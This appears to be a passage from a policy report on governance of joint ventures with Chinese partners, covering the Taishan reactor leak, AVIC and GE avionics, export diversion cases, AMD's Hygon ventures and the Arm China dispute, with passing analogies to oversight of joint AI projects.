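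An EPR's core has more than 60,000 fuel rods, which are thin metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. If the tube wall, or cladding, cracks, radioactive gases such as krypton and xenon escape into the primary circuit, the closed loop of water that carries heat away from the core. The French nuclear society SFEN explains in *Decoding News From Taishan* that the cladding is the first of three barriers. The other two, the primary circuit and the containment building, still separate gas in the coolant from the open air.

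| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | First signs of a problem in reactor 1 |
| December 2020 | EDF learns that the operator is discussing the limits on gas in the coolant |
| 3 and 8 June 2021 | Framatome asks the US government for permission to help |
| 14 June | CNN reports the request; EDF calls for an extraordinary board meeting |
| 16 June | China's nuclear regulator confirms that fuel rods are damaged |
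| 22 July | The board meets; EDF says it would shut down such a reactor in France |
| 30 July | CGN announces the shutdown |
| 22 August | Workers finish unloading the fuel |
| 15 August 2022 | Planned date for reconnecting the reactor to the grid |

At first the two owners made similar statements. CGN said on 13 June that conditions in and around the plant were normal. EDF's *Information relating to reactor n°1 of Taishan nuclear power plant* called the gas "a known phenomenon", and a spokesman said it was premature to talk about stopping the reactor. But EDF also wanted the operator to present all its data to the board. Bloomberg's *China Nuclear Plant Issue Prompts Call for Meeting From EDF* reported that EDF had known since December that the operator was discussing the gas limits.

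The regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, estimated that about five rods had damaged cladding. That was less than 0.01% of the total, while the reactor's design allowed for 0.25%, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. A whistleblower later told CRIIRAD, a French radiation-monitoring group, that about 70 rods had leaked, according to the group's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021). Nobody has publicly confirmed that number. Even 70 rods would be 0.11% of the total, which is within the design allowance.

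By the board meeting on 22 July, EDF had analysed more of the operator's data and changed its position. EDF (2021) said publicly that the gas was still below the plant's limits, which it called consistent with international practice. But it said the situation was evolving, and that under its procedures in France it would shut the reactor down to understand the problem and stop it from developing. It added that at Taishan "the corresponding decisions belong to TNPJVC".

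### French and Chinese limits

The two owners could read the same measurements differently because France and China had different limits. Le Figaro reported that a French reactor must shut down within 48 hours if radioactivity from gas in the coolant reaches 150 gigabecquerels per tonne of water, and that the level at Taishan in late May was around twice that, according to a summary by Japan's Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. The Taishan level would therefore have been about 300 gigabecquerels per tonne.

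A survey by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2014) lists earlier French limits on the total of several radioactive gases in the coolant. These applied to the older 1,300-megawatt reactors, not to the EPR. Where two limits appear below, which one applies depends on the ratio of two forms of caesium in the water, which helps indicate how heavily the leaking fuel has been used.

| Gas in the coolant (gigabecquerels per tonne) | Action in France |
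|---|---|
| Above 10 | Closer monitoring |
| Above 50 or 100 | Shutdown within eight days |
| Above 100 or 500 | Shutdown within two days |

An older French reactor at 300 would probably have had to shut down within eight days, and possibly within two. The rise at Taishan had already lasted for months.

France was stricter than some other countries, however. In the same survey, Belgium required a shutdown only when one of the gases, xenon-133, exceeded about 8,100 gigabecquerels per tonne, while the limit at Ringhals in Sweden was 74. Since limits in experienced nuclear countries differed by a factor of more than a hundred, EDF could reasonably say both that the Chinese limits were normal and that it would have stopped the reactor in France.

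The change in the Chinese limit is more worrying. According to WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021), which carried CNN's report, Framatome wrote in a memo to the US Department of Energy that the shutdown limit had originally matched the French one. As more fuel failed, the Chinese regulator more than doubled it. By 30 May the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit, and Framatome suspected that the operator would ask for another increase. That level is more than 1.8 times the original limit, which fits Le Figaro's figure of about twice.

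The regulator denied raising the limits on radiation outside the plant, but S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021) reports that it said it had approved a higher limit for gas in the coolant. Framatome had said the limit applied to "off-site" doses, so the two sides may have been describing the same change. If so, Framatome's main accusation was correct, because the regulator had relaxed a limit that would otherwise have forced a shutdown.

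There could have been a good technical reason for this, since Taishan 1 was the first EPR in operation and its original limit may have been more cautious than necessary. But it is hard to trust a safety limit that is raised when the reactor approaches it, and the regulator gave no detailed public justification. Guangdong was also short of electricity, and more than 20 of its cities were rationing power to some companies. The Chinese state owned most of the plant, regulated it and needed its electricity. France had a similar conflict of interest at home, where the government owned most of EDF, but the French regulator had no authority at Taishan.

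### Why Framatome wrote to Washington

In its memo of 8 June, Framatome called the leak "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". Days later, it said publicly that the plant was "operating within the safety parameters". The memo's purpose helps explain the contradiction. CGN was on the US Entity List, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so Framatome needed a waiver to share American technical help with the plant. Only two grounds could justify a waiver, and one was an "imminent radiological threat", the exact phrase in Framatome's memo.

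The memo is therefore weak evidence that the public was in danger. American officials who assessed it did not think the plant was at "crisis level". The International Atomic Energy Agency told Reuters that it had no indication of a radiological incident (Claims Journal, 2021). Framatome may have chosen the wording mainly because a milder description would not have qualified.

The episode also shows a drawback of export controls in a shared project. The controls were meant to keep American nuclear technology from CGN, but they also delayed the reactor's designer when it wanted to help with a safety problem. They also had a benefit, because the designer's request for permission to help led the American government to look into the leak and CNN to report it. Without the request, EDF might have raised its concerns only in the boardroom.

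### Who could stop the reactor

EDF could ask for a board meeting, analyse the operator's data and argue for a shutdown, but it could not order one. Its 30% stake was too small to decide anything alone, and even if the provincial company had sided with it, the two would have held only 49%. Outside help was also limited. *Taishan EPR* (2021), published by the French nuclear regulator ASN, states that the Chinese operator had prime responsibility for safety and the Chinese regulator was responsible for oversight.

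Raising its stake to 50% would have let EDF block every resolution, but the reactor would have kept running while the owners argued, because a deadlock favours the owner who is content with the status quo. To stop the reactor, EDF would have needed a contractual right to order a shutdown alone, or a rule that the reactor had to stop unless both owners agreed to continue. Any right to halt AI training in a joint project raises the same problem.

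EDF had influence that did not depend on votes. Its engineers helped CGN run its whole fleet, and its subsidiary had designed the reactor and made the fuel. CGN would have found it awkward to ignore EDF, particularly after EDF had said publicly what it would do in France. The operator had also let EDF see enough data to form an independent view, without which a minority owner could not have made a credible public objection.

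On 30 July, eight days after the board meeting, CGN announced that the operator would take the reactor offline to find the cause and replace the damaged fuel. It maintained that the damage was within the permitted range and that the reactor could "continue to operate stably", according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*. CGN described the shutdown as "conservative decision-making" after full discussion between Chinese and French engineers.

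EDF's public statement probably contributed to the shutdown. *World's first EPR nuclear reactor shuts down for examination* (2021), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that CGN had been under pressure from its French partner. It quoted Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, who thought the two sides had reached a compromise. Lin added that CGN had picked a time when the grid connection was under maintenance, which reduced the cost of stopping. The gas may also have been approaching the revised limit, in which case the operator might have had to stop soon anyway, but neither owner published measurements that would settle this.

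The shutdown was expensive for both owners. The reactor was offline for five months of 2021 alone, when it could have generated more than 6 terawatt-hours of electricity at full power, about a third of what the plant's two reactors produced that year. EDF bore its share of that loss, but it also stood to gain from an inspection, because it was building another EPR at Flamanville in France and needed to know whether the fault would appear there too. The French regulator wanted the same information before it let Flamanville start. EDF's caution was therefore partly in its own interest, though this does not make its advice wrong.

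EDF had said in June that nobody could determine the cause while the reactor was running. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*, after workers unloaded the fuel, investigators found that small parts holding the rods in place had broken and that the cladding near the bottom of the rods had worn through. They also found signs that water flow was affecting the assemblies, the bundles that hold the rods. EDF said the findings could lead to changes in how the fuel was made. The fault seems to have lain at least partly in equipment from EDF's own subsidiary, not in how the Chinese operator ran the plant.

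The Chinese regulator inspected the reactor in late July 2022 and approved its restart. World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage* (2022) reported that the reactor had returned to the grid after more than a year offline. CGN's announcement did not include the number of failed rods, so the difference between the regulator's figure of five and the whistleblower's figure of 70 remains unexplained.

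## Aviation ventures with AVIC and the military use of civil technology

Framatome needed American permission to help at the Taishan reactor because one of the plant's owners was on the Entity List. Foreign aerospace companies face a more basic problem with AVIC, the Chinese state group that makes parts for airliners, because it also builds almost all of China's warplanes. When they share technology with AVIC, they may be helping China's air force as well as a future competitor.

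### A partner that builds airliner parts and bombers

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) answers to the central government. In a letter to the Secretary of War, the US House committee that investigates competition with China described AVIC as the maker of essentially all of China's home-built military planes, drones and helicopters (Select Committee on China, 2026). One subsidiary, Xi'an Aircraft, has developed a bomber, a fighter-bomber and a military transport. Since 2011 it has also had a joint venture with the French company Safran to make parts of the housings around airliner engines.

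COMAC, which makes the C919 airliner, is a different state-owned company, but it also has military links. According to the letter, its manufacturing subsidiary in Shanghai has helped build or repair more than 3,400 aircraft for the Chinese air force and navy.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. A report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) lists it among China's main industrial policies. The policy matters most for civilian companies that would not otherwise deal with the military. AVIC hardly needs it, because its civil and military businesses belong to the same group. An AVIC engineer can move from civil to military work without leaving the group, whereas know-how from a car venture reached other firms when workers changed employers.

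Such a move does not necessarily break any rule. Export officials use "diversion" to mean a use that violates the conditions of a licence or contract. The committee's letter describes military reuse that may not have involved diversion. China based its Z-8 military helicopter on a French design more than 50 years old, and developed a civil helicopter, the AC313, from the Z-8. The navy later used technology from the AC313 in another military helicopter. The letter acknowledges that the United States does much the same when it turns Boeing airliners into patrol planes and tankers.

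### GE's avionics venture for the C919

In November 2009 the American company General Electric (GE) announced a joint venture with AVIC to make avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft. Each side owns half of the venture, now called AVIAGE Systems. AVIC holds its half through a subsidiary for civil avionics, according to Datenna, a firm that tracks Chinese joint ventures.

GE contributed its integrated modular avionics, which runs many tasks on shared computers, whereas older airliners have a separate computer for each task. The venture's first order was for the C919, and GE Aviation calls the system the "backbone of the airplane's networks and electronics". The venture also won the contracts for the displays, maintenance system, flight recorders and flight management system, but it planned to get most of this equipment from its parent companies and outside suppliers.

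GE committed more to the venture than a licence for one airliner. A report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cited by the defence journalist Minnick (2012), found that the deal would transfer ownership of GE's existing civil avionics operations to China. The venture would also become the "single route-to-market" for both parents' integrated avionics. GE put a core product into a company where it had only half the votes, whereas Volkswagen kept its gearboxes in companies it controlled.

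GE Aviation defended the deal in *Avionics Joint Venture (JV) with Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)* (2011). It said the venture was creating at least 300 jobs in the United States, and that foreign companies would take the Chinese business if GE did not compete for it. Two American rivals, Honeywell and Rockwell Collins, had already formed ventures in China, so GE's position was much like Kawasaki's with its trains.

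Critics thought GE was giving up too much. AINonline's *GE-Avic Deal Highlights Old Suspicions* (2011) reports that Steven Pearlstein of the Washington Post accused GE of selling American "crown jewels" for access to a "rigged" market. In October 2011 two members of Congress, Randy Forbes and Frank Wolf, raised a military objection in letters to the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, and asked for a national security review. Forbes wrote that the technology was originally developed for the F-22 and F-35 fighters and could end up in China's new stealth fighter, according to an account on the China Speakers Bureau website.

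GE disputed the history. In *GE* (2011), an article on Military.com, its spokesman Rick Kennedy said there was "no correlation" between the C919 system and GE's products for the F-22. GE also said it had developed the system commercially, without direct government funding. But its statement said only that the technology had "no immediate application for military aircraft", and an executive told Minnick that the outcome had "no current direct military application". Neither sentence rules out later military use, and the committee's 2026 letter lists modular avionics among the civil technologies that are easy to adapt for military aircraft.

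The safeguards GE described were mostly contractual. The venture was not allowed to support any military application, independent auditors would check its compliance, and the contract included "significant remedies" for a breach. GE also withheld its synthetic vision technology, which shows pilots a computer-generated picture of the terrain. Withholding a technology is probably the strongest of these protections because it does not depend on anyone's honesty. Auditors can examine sales records and access to files, but they can't easily find out whether an engineer has applied knowledge from the venture to a military project.

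There is no public evidence that anyone diverted technology from GE's venture. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China published the results of a long investigation into Western aerospace companies in China. The committee's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) lists no diversion at the venture among its findings, which describe lawful commercial deals that passed advanced technology and expertise to Chinese firms. Military avionics are secret, so a diversion could have gone unnoticed. But the committee strongly opposed these ventures and was looking for examples, so it would probably have publicised a proven case.

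The committee found that GE, Honeywell and Collins had repeatedly obtained US licences for transfers involving Chinese military end users, as part of civil aircraft programmes. The companies replied that the US government had approved all of their cooperation, according to *美国国会建议严控对华航空航天投资 空客GE面临新风险* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Both statements can be true. The companies may have done only what their licences permitted, which suggests that the main disagreement is over what Washington should have allowed.

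The committee also identified a gap in the reviews. Forbes and Wolf had wanted several bodies to review GE's plan, including the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). But CFIUS examines foreign purchases of American businesses, so it is poorly suited to a deal in which an American company takes its technology to a venture in China.

### Airbus in Tianjin

Airbus has assembled A320-family airliners in Tianjin since 2008, in a joint venture whose Chinese owners include AVIC. The venture's workers learn how to join the large sections, install equipment and test a finished plane. This experience is valuable to China, which wants to build its own airliners. But the workers do not need to know why Airbus's designers in Europe chose a particular wing shape or how they wrote the flight-control software. Staff at GE's venture had to understand their product much more deeply,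 because they were developing the system for a new aircraft.

Keeping the design at home also gives Airbus some power over the factory, which cannot build A320s for long without parts and engineering support from abroad. The arrangement probably gives AVIC less it could use in a warplane, though Airbus has other links with the group. In December 2025 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Pentagon about Airbus's ties to Chinese companies including Xi'an Aircraft, according to Shepardson. Moolenaar says the French government is blocking the committee from getting basic information about French aerospace companies in China, so the committee's concerns about Airbus are hard to assess.

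### The machine tools at Nanchang

The two best-documented diversions in Chinese aviation arose from sales. In 1992 the American planemaker McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for China's military and for many of its civil aviation firms. In 1994 McDonnell Douglas arranged to sell CATIC the machine tools from an Ohio plant it was closing, supposedly to make parts for the airliners. The plant had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile.

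*Export Controls* (1996), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, describes the sale. McDonnell Douglas valued the tools at about $5 million, while the airliner programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion. CATIC wrote to the company in 1993 that selling the tools would have "a big influence" on the programme. McDonnell Douglas therefore had a strong commercial reason to want the export licences, whatever it thought of the buyer.

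Defence officials had doubts because the tools could make far more parts than 40 airliners required, and the factory meant to receive them did not exist yet. The Commerce Department approved the export on 14 September 1994 with conditions. CATIC had to promise in writing to use the tools only for the airliners and related civil work, and to store them in one place until the factory was ready. McDonnell Douglas had to inspect them every quarter. The day before the approval, the US embassy had reported that CATIC still had not decided where to build the factory. Defence officials said they never received that message.

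In March 1995 McDonnell Douglas checked the tools and found that six had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters and cruise missiles and had no part in the airliner programme. One was a large press for shaping sheet metal. It was not yet working, but it already stood in a new building designed for it, so the move was probably not a last-minute storage problem. A Commerce Department investigation later found that three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the export rules, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*.

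McDonnell Douglas then asked to leave the six tools at Nanchang, to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused to license this use and had the tools moved to the airliner factory in Shanghai. GAO concluded that the tools got there before anyone could misuse them. But Commerce's enforcement office did not formally investigate until six months after the company's report. The Justice Department later indicted both McDonnell Douglas and CATIC on 16 counts, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ INDICTS MCDONNELL DOUGLAS, CATIC FOR ILLEGAL EXPORTS TO CHINA*.

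CATIC's written promise did not prevent the diversion, but a senior Commerce official thought it gave the government leverage to demand that the tools be moved. The inspections worked better, since the first proper inventory exposed the problem. However, they depended on the seller, because China objected to checks by American officials and embassy staff did not visit Nanchang.

The inspectors' task was also easier because they only had to count large machines. Checking what the machines produced would have been much harder. One official warned during the licensing review that company staff could recognise a part that did not belong to the airliner but might not know whether it was military. Others pointed out that the meters required on the tools would record how long a machine had run but not what it had made. Inspectors at a joint AI project could face the same difficulty if they could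 measure how much computing power it used but not what it was training.

### Engine software for an attack helicopter

In the second case, the seller knew about the military use from the start. The United States had banned arms exports to China after the Chinese army attacked protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China wanted to build its first modern attack helicopter, the Z-10, and sought Western help by presenting the helicopter as a civil project. Pratt & Whitney Canada, a subsidiary of the American company United Technologies, supplied the engines.

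Pratt & Whitney Canada decided on its own that the engines needed no US licence, because they were the same as those it already sold for a Chinese civil helicopter. But Hamilton Sundstrand, an American sister company, had modified the engines' control software for a military helicopter, which made the software a defence article under US law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Technologies Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges*, Pratt & Whitney Canada sent six versions of the software to China without a licence in 2002 and 2003.

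Pratt & Whitney Canada told the Canadian government in 2000 that the engines had a military use but did not mention an attack helicopter, according to Nextgov's *Illegal software export helped China develop its first attack helicopter* (2012). When it asked Hamilton Sundstrand for the software in 2002, it did not mention any military use. Hamilton Sundstrand realised there might be a problem by early 2004 and stopped work. Pratt & Whitney Canada then modified the software itself and kept exporting it until June 2005.

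The company's Chinese customers had said they would develop a civil version of the helicopter in parallel. Marketing staff privately wondered whether this version was "real or imagined", but the company hoped to become the exclusive supplier for it. It estimated that the civil market could be worth as much as $2 billion.

The scheme came to light only because an investor group asked United Technologies about the helicopter in early 2006. The companies reported the exports that July but falsely said they had not known until 2003 or 2004 that the helicopter was military. In 2012 Pratt & Whitney Canada pleaded guilty to breaking the arms export law and making false statements. Together with United Technologies and Hamilton Sundstrand, it agreed to pay more than $75 million. The government could suspend up to $20 million of that if United Technologies spent the money on better compliance.

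By then the Chinese army had been receiving Z-10s for about three years. The American authorities could have the machine tools moved out of Nanchang, but no settlement could undo what China's engineers had gained from the software. An end-use promise also offered little protection, because the seller had reasons to accept a story it doubted, and inspections by the same company would hardly have been more reliable.

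Both cases are relevant to joint ventures because the seller's hopes for future business affected how it treated the buyer. A foreign owner has more people inside the factory than an ordinary seller, so it should notice a diversion more easily, but it also has more to lose by reporting one. The House committee similarly criticized export controls in general for relying on companies to investigate their partners even when the companies had a commercial interest in continuing the relationship. The independent auditors in GE's venture partly address this problem if they have enough access and don't depend on the two owners for their next contract.

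### American restrictions since 2020

The United States has put AVIC and related companies on several lists, which have different legal effects.

| Date | List | Company | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Commerce Department's military end users | COMAC's Shanghai manufacturing subsidiary | Suppliers need a licence for certain US goods |
| June 2021 | Treasury's Chinese military-industrial companies | AVIC | Americans may not invest in its traded shares |
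| January 2025 | Pentagon's Chinese military companies | COMAC's Shanghai subsidiary and Xi'an Aircraft | Limits on Pentagon business |

None of these lists by itself prohibits an American company from having a joint venture with AVIC. A manufacturer can therefore own half of a business in China while facing restrictions on what it sends there.

The larger interruption began around the end of May 2025, when the Trump administration suspended exports of aircraft technology to COMAC in retaliation for China's limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and engines (ch-aviation; Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*). The suspension covered GE's engines for the C919 and the smaller C909, along with parts from Honeywell and RTX, and lasted about five weeks, according to The Air Current. Chen (2025), in *US Clears Restart of Jet Engine Exports to China*,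 reported on 4 July that the US government had agreed to let deliveries resume, and GE confirmed on 7 July that they had resumed.

The C919's engine comes from CFM International, which GE and Safran own equally. An American export ban applied to the engine even though Safran, a French company, owns half of CFM. COMAC and CFM had done nothing new to provoke the ban. A government dispute over something unrelated may disrupt a joint venture that depends on American technology as much as a breach of contract would.

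### Parts as leverage in 2026

GE was still doing business with China's civil aircraft programmes in July 2026, when it announced the sale of ten spare engines for the C909 to a Chinese leasing company (GE Aerospace, 2026). But by the autumn American officials were again using the supply of aircraft parts to put pressure on China, according to *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Commerce Department had slowed licences for parts and was limiting how many COMAC could buy, to stop it stockpiling them. The two governments had extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, but China could not get firm guarantees of spare parts for the 200 Boeing jets it had agreed to buy.

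The House committee wants to go much further. Its November 2026 report recommended that the US aviation regulator refuse to certify aircraft made in China and that the Treasury restrict American investment in Chinese aerospace. The committee also supports a bill that would require defence contractors to disclose their relationships with Chinese military companies, according to China Money Network's *House China Committee Urges U.S. to Block Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (2026). *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification* (Chu, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who accuse American politicians of politicising normal business cooperation.

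The committee concedes that American restrictions alone would hurt American companies without cutting China off from much Western technology, because companies in allied countries would take over the business. Engines may be harder to replace in the short term. China is developing its own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026) reports that the engine has completed most of its certification tests and could receive approval in 2027 or 2028. Its developers hope it will burn 7% less fuel than the current engine.

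COMAC would still depend on CFM for a time after the engine was approved, because it would have to test the engine on the C919 and have the modified aircraft certified. These steps are needed because a different engine affects the loads on the airframe, the airflow over the wings and the flight controls. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base, said that the new engine was not meant to replace imported ones entirely, but that China's need for one went far beyond its commercial use.

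## Chip joint ventures under US sanctions, and the fight for control of Arm China

American restrictions on AVIC did not stop Western companies from owning joint ventures with it. The United States went further in computer chips, and in June 2019 it cut off two companies that the American chipmaker AMD owned with a Chinese partner, although both owners wanted to continue. Qualcomm's server-chip venture in Guizhou closed the same spring without such an order. Arm China's owners agreed in 2020 to dismiss its chief executive, but needed almost two years to do it.

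### AMD's deal with Sugon

AMD and Intel make nearly all x86 processors, the type used in most personal computers and servers. When Lisa Su became AMD's chief executive in October 2014, the company was so short of cash that some analysts expected it to seek bankruptcy protection. Three weeks later, Su flew to Beijing, where a vice-minister urged AMD to work with China, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019).

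In February 2016 AMD agreed to license its x86 technology to two joint ventures with THATIC, an investment company in Tianjin. THATIC was backed by Sugon, a supercomputer maker linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which belongs to the central government. AMD would receive $293 million in fees, plus royalties on the chips. That April it also announced a $371 million payment from a buyer controlled by a state chip fund, in exchange for 85% of two factories.

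| | Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (Hygon) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51% | 30% |
| THATIC's share | 49% | 70% |
| Work | Held the licence to AMD's designs and managed production | Designed and sold the products that used them |

This structure let AMD keep a majority of the company that handled its designs, and let its partner present the finished chip as Chinese because it came from a company under Chinese control. Some American officials thought AMD had chosen two linked companies to get around regulators. AMD said it had done so for business and technical reasons, and to comply with the rules.

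Hygon had limited freedom to change the processor. Its first chips, code-named Dhyana, were close copies of AMD's EPYC server processors without AMD's encryption technology. AMD did not need an export licence because it had removed the parts that would have required one. Hygon added China's own encryption standards, but the core that does the computing remained AMD's. AMD licensed only Zen, the design behind its first EPYC chips, and Su said in 2019 that no later designs would follow.

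AMD said it had "significant protections" against misuse and reverse engineering, but did not describe them. The US sanctions order lists Hygon on the 11th floor of a building in Chengdu and HMC on the 12th. The engineers may have worked elsewhere, but a legal boundary between two companies is hard to enforce when they share a building and an owner.

### The security case and AMD's reply

The case against the ventures rested mainly on Sugon. According to the Commerce Department's order, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), Sugon was one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale supercomputers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers. Another of the three, a military university, had been on the Entity List since 2015 for using American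 chips in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions.

The department listed both joint ventures because Sugon's ownership created a "significant risk" that they would become involved in activities against American interests. It did not allege that either had done anything wrong, and AMD's stake in them did not prevent the listing.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reproduces AMD's reply. AMD said it had begun briefing the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies in 2015, before it formed the ventures, and had received "no objections whatsoever". AMD also said that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted, and that better processors were already on sale.

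The Wall Street Journal's sources recalled more resistance from US officials. Shortly before AMD announced the deal, Pentagon officials learned that the partners were telling audiences in China that the venture could make the country a leader in processors. The officials looked for ways to undo the deal and repeatedly asked AMD to submit it to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment. AMD replied that CFIUS had no authority over such a venture, and the Treasury eventually agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department told AMD in writing that it suspected a breach of export controls, which AMD denied.

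Both accounts could be mostly true, because AMD's briefings began in 2015 and the known objections came later. The 2017 letter is harder to reconcile with AMD's claim that no agency had objected to the transfer, unless AMD meant only the period before the transfer began. The letter led to no public charge against the company.

The best-known criticism came from Robert Spalding, a retired general and former National Security Council official, who said AMD had handed over "the keys to the kingdom". Fortune (2019) notes that Spalding had left the council after a controversy over his plan for a government-led 5G network. The phrase is an exaggeration, since China already had a weaker source of x86 chips in Zhaoxin, a venture between the Taiwanese company VIA and the city of Shanghai. But Zhaoxin's processors were far slower than AMD's, which made them less useful for supercomputers.

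The venture's American managers told staff that the chip was for commercial customers such as Baidu and Tencent, while Sugon told Chinese state media that the technology could help build an exascale supercomputer. A general-purpose processor can be used for both. Sun Ninghui, who ran a computing institute that worked closely with Sugon, compared the strategy to China's approach to high-speed trains.

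### A ban after the designs had arrived

A bill introduced in Congress in November 2017 would have given CFIUS power over ventures like this one, but companies lobbied against the provision, and the law passed in August 2018 left it out. The Pentagon then submitted AMD's deal to CFIUS itself, although the Treasury thought the committee had no power to review it, and the filing had no effect. The main tool left was the Entity List, which could stop AMD from sending anything more but could not recover what it had already sent.

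The listing took effect on 24 June 2019. It required a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and officials would normally refuse one. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Any one of these departments can therefore keep a joint venture on the list, much as a minority owner can block a reserved matter, but the venture's owners have no vote.

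AMD obeyed the order and stopped transferring technology. By then it had little licence income left to lose. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, it had recorded $226 million from 2016 to 2018 and another $60 million in the first quarter of 2019, for a total of $286 million, or about 98% of the original fee.

After the ban, AMD's Chinese partners kept making the current chip and went on to produce new generations of it. Experts had told the Wall Street Journal that the ban would make new generations hard for China to produce, and they were unsure whether the partners could keep making even the current one. THATIC took the Hygon name and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022. It has since sold several generations of x86 server processors, which it says its own engineers developed from the licensed design. It has also sold AI accelerators. Its annual revenue rose from about 380 million yuan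 in 2019 to 9.2 billion in 2024, and it was still in business in 2026.

Higher sales do not prove that Hygon has caught up with AMD. The Chinese government has pushed public bodies and state companies to buy Chinese chips, so Hygon has had some customers who could not easily choose American ones. American sanctions probably strengthened that policy, and may have helped Hygon's sales while slowing its engineering.

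AMD's accounts for 2022 still include $102 million of income from the licence, partly royalties on chips it was no longer allowed to help with. The sanctions therefore stopped the two companies from working together but left the licence in force.

### Qualcomm's venture in Guizhou

Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, founded its server-chip venture, Guizhou Huaxintong Semiconductor, in January 2016 with Guizhou, a relatively poor province that was trying to attract data centres. A province-owned investment company held 55% and Qualcomm held 45%. Qualcomm had paid a $975 million antitrust fine in China in 2015, so it had good reason to want better relations with the authorities.

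Huaxintong adapted Qualcomm's server processor, Centriq, for Chinese customers. It announced in November 2018 that its first chip was in mass production. In April 2019 it told its staff that it would close at the end of the month.

Relations between the United States and China were bad at the time. The United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, and in July 2018 Qualcomm had abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because China did not approve it. Either owner might have hesitated to put more money into a venture that export controls could cut off. But Huaxintong was not on the Entity List, and Huawei's listing, which alarmed the whole industry, came only in May 2019.

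The better explanation is that Qualcomm had given up on server chips. In early 2018, while fighting off a takeover by its rival Broadcom, it promised shareholders it would cut $1 billion in costs, and it then wound down its Centriq server chip business. Centriq used Arm's technology instead of x86, and few customers anywhere had moved their servers to Arm. Without a new Centriq, Huaxintong had nothing to base its next chip on.

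So Qualcomm, the minority owner, could effectively end the venture without a vote by stopping development of the product the venture depended on. The province's 55% stake didn't allow it to make Qualcomm continue. AMD's partner was in a stronger position when its supply of new designs stopped, since it had a proven processor, a related supercomputer company that wanted to use that processor, and a protected market.

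### The dismissal that did not take effect

Arm licenses processor designs to chipmakers, and its technology is in almost every smartphone. In 2018 Arm, then wholly owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, sold 51% of its Chinese business for $775 million to a group led by HOPU, a Chinese private equity firm. HOPU is private, but its partners in the purchase reportedly included state-backed funds. The resulting company, Arm China, is based in Shenzhen and has the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers.

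In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss Allen Wu, its chairman and chief executive. Arm, the main foreign owner, and HOPU, the main Chinese owner, both supported the dismissal. They said Wu had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, which he denied. Wu refused to leave, and the vote had no practical effect for almost two years.

Wu could stay because of two features of Chinese company law and practice. The first is the company seal, or chop, a stamp that the company registers with the authorities. Banks, courts and government offices generally treat a stamped document as the company's own act, much like a document with an authorised signature elsewhere. Whoever holds the seal can therefore sign contracts for the company and refuse to stamp documents the board wants to issue.

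The second is the post of legal representative, the one person every Chinese company names in its public registration who can legally act for it. At Arm China this was Wu. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* reports that Shenzhen authorities continued to recognise Wu after the dismissal.

A company would normally need its seal on an application to register a new legal representative, and would normally need its legal representative to replace the seal. Wu had the seal and was the legal representative, so a board resolution could not change either unless officials were willing to accept an application without the old seal.

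Meanwhile, Arm could not audit Arm China's finances. eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* suggests that this may have contributed to the failure of Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, though opposition from competition regulators is enough to explain the failure. The audit problem also held up SoftBank's plans to list Arm's shares. In March 2022 Arm transferred its stake in Arm China to a SoftBank subsidiary so that Arm could go public without owning the disputed company directly.

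### What officials in Shenzhen did

The impasse ended when the Shenzhen market regulator registered Liu Renchen as Arm China's legal representative on 28 April 2022. In a joint statement the next day, Arm (2022), HOPU and SoftBank said the board had voted unanimously to appoint Liu and Eric Chen, a SoftBank executive, as co-chief executives. As legal representative, Liu could apply for a new seal, which would make the one Wu held useless.

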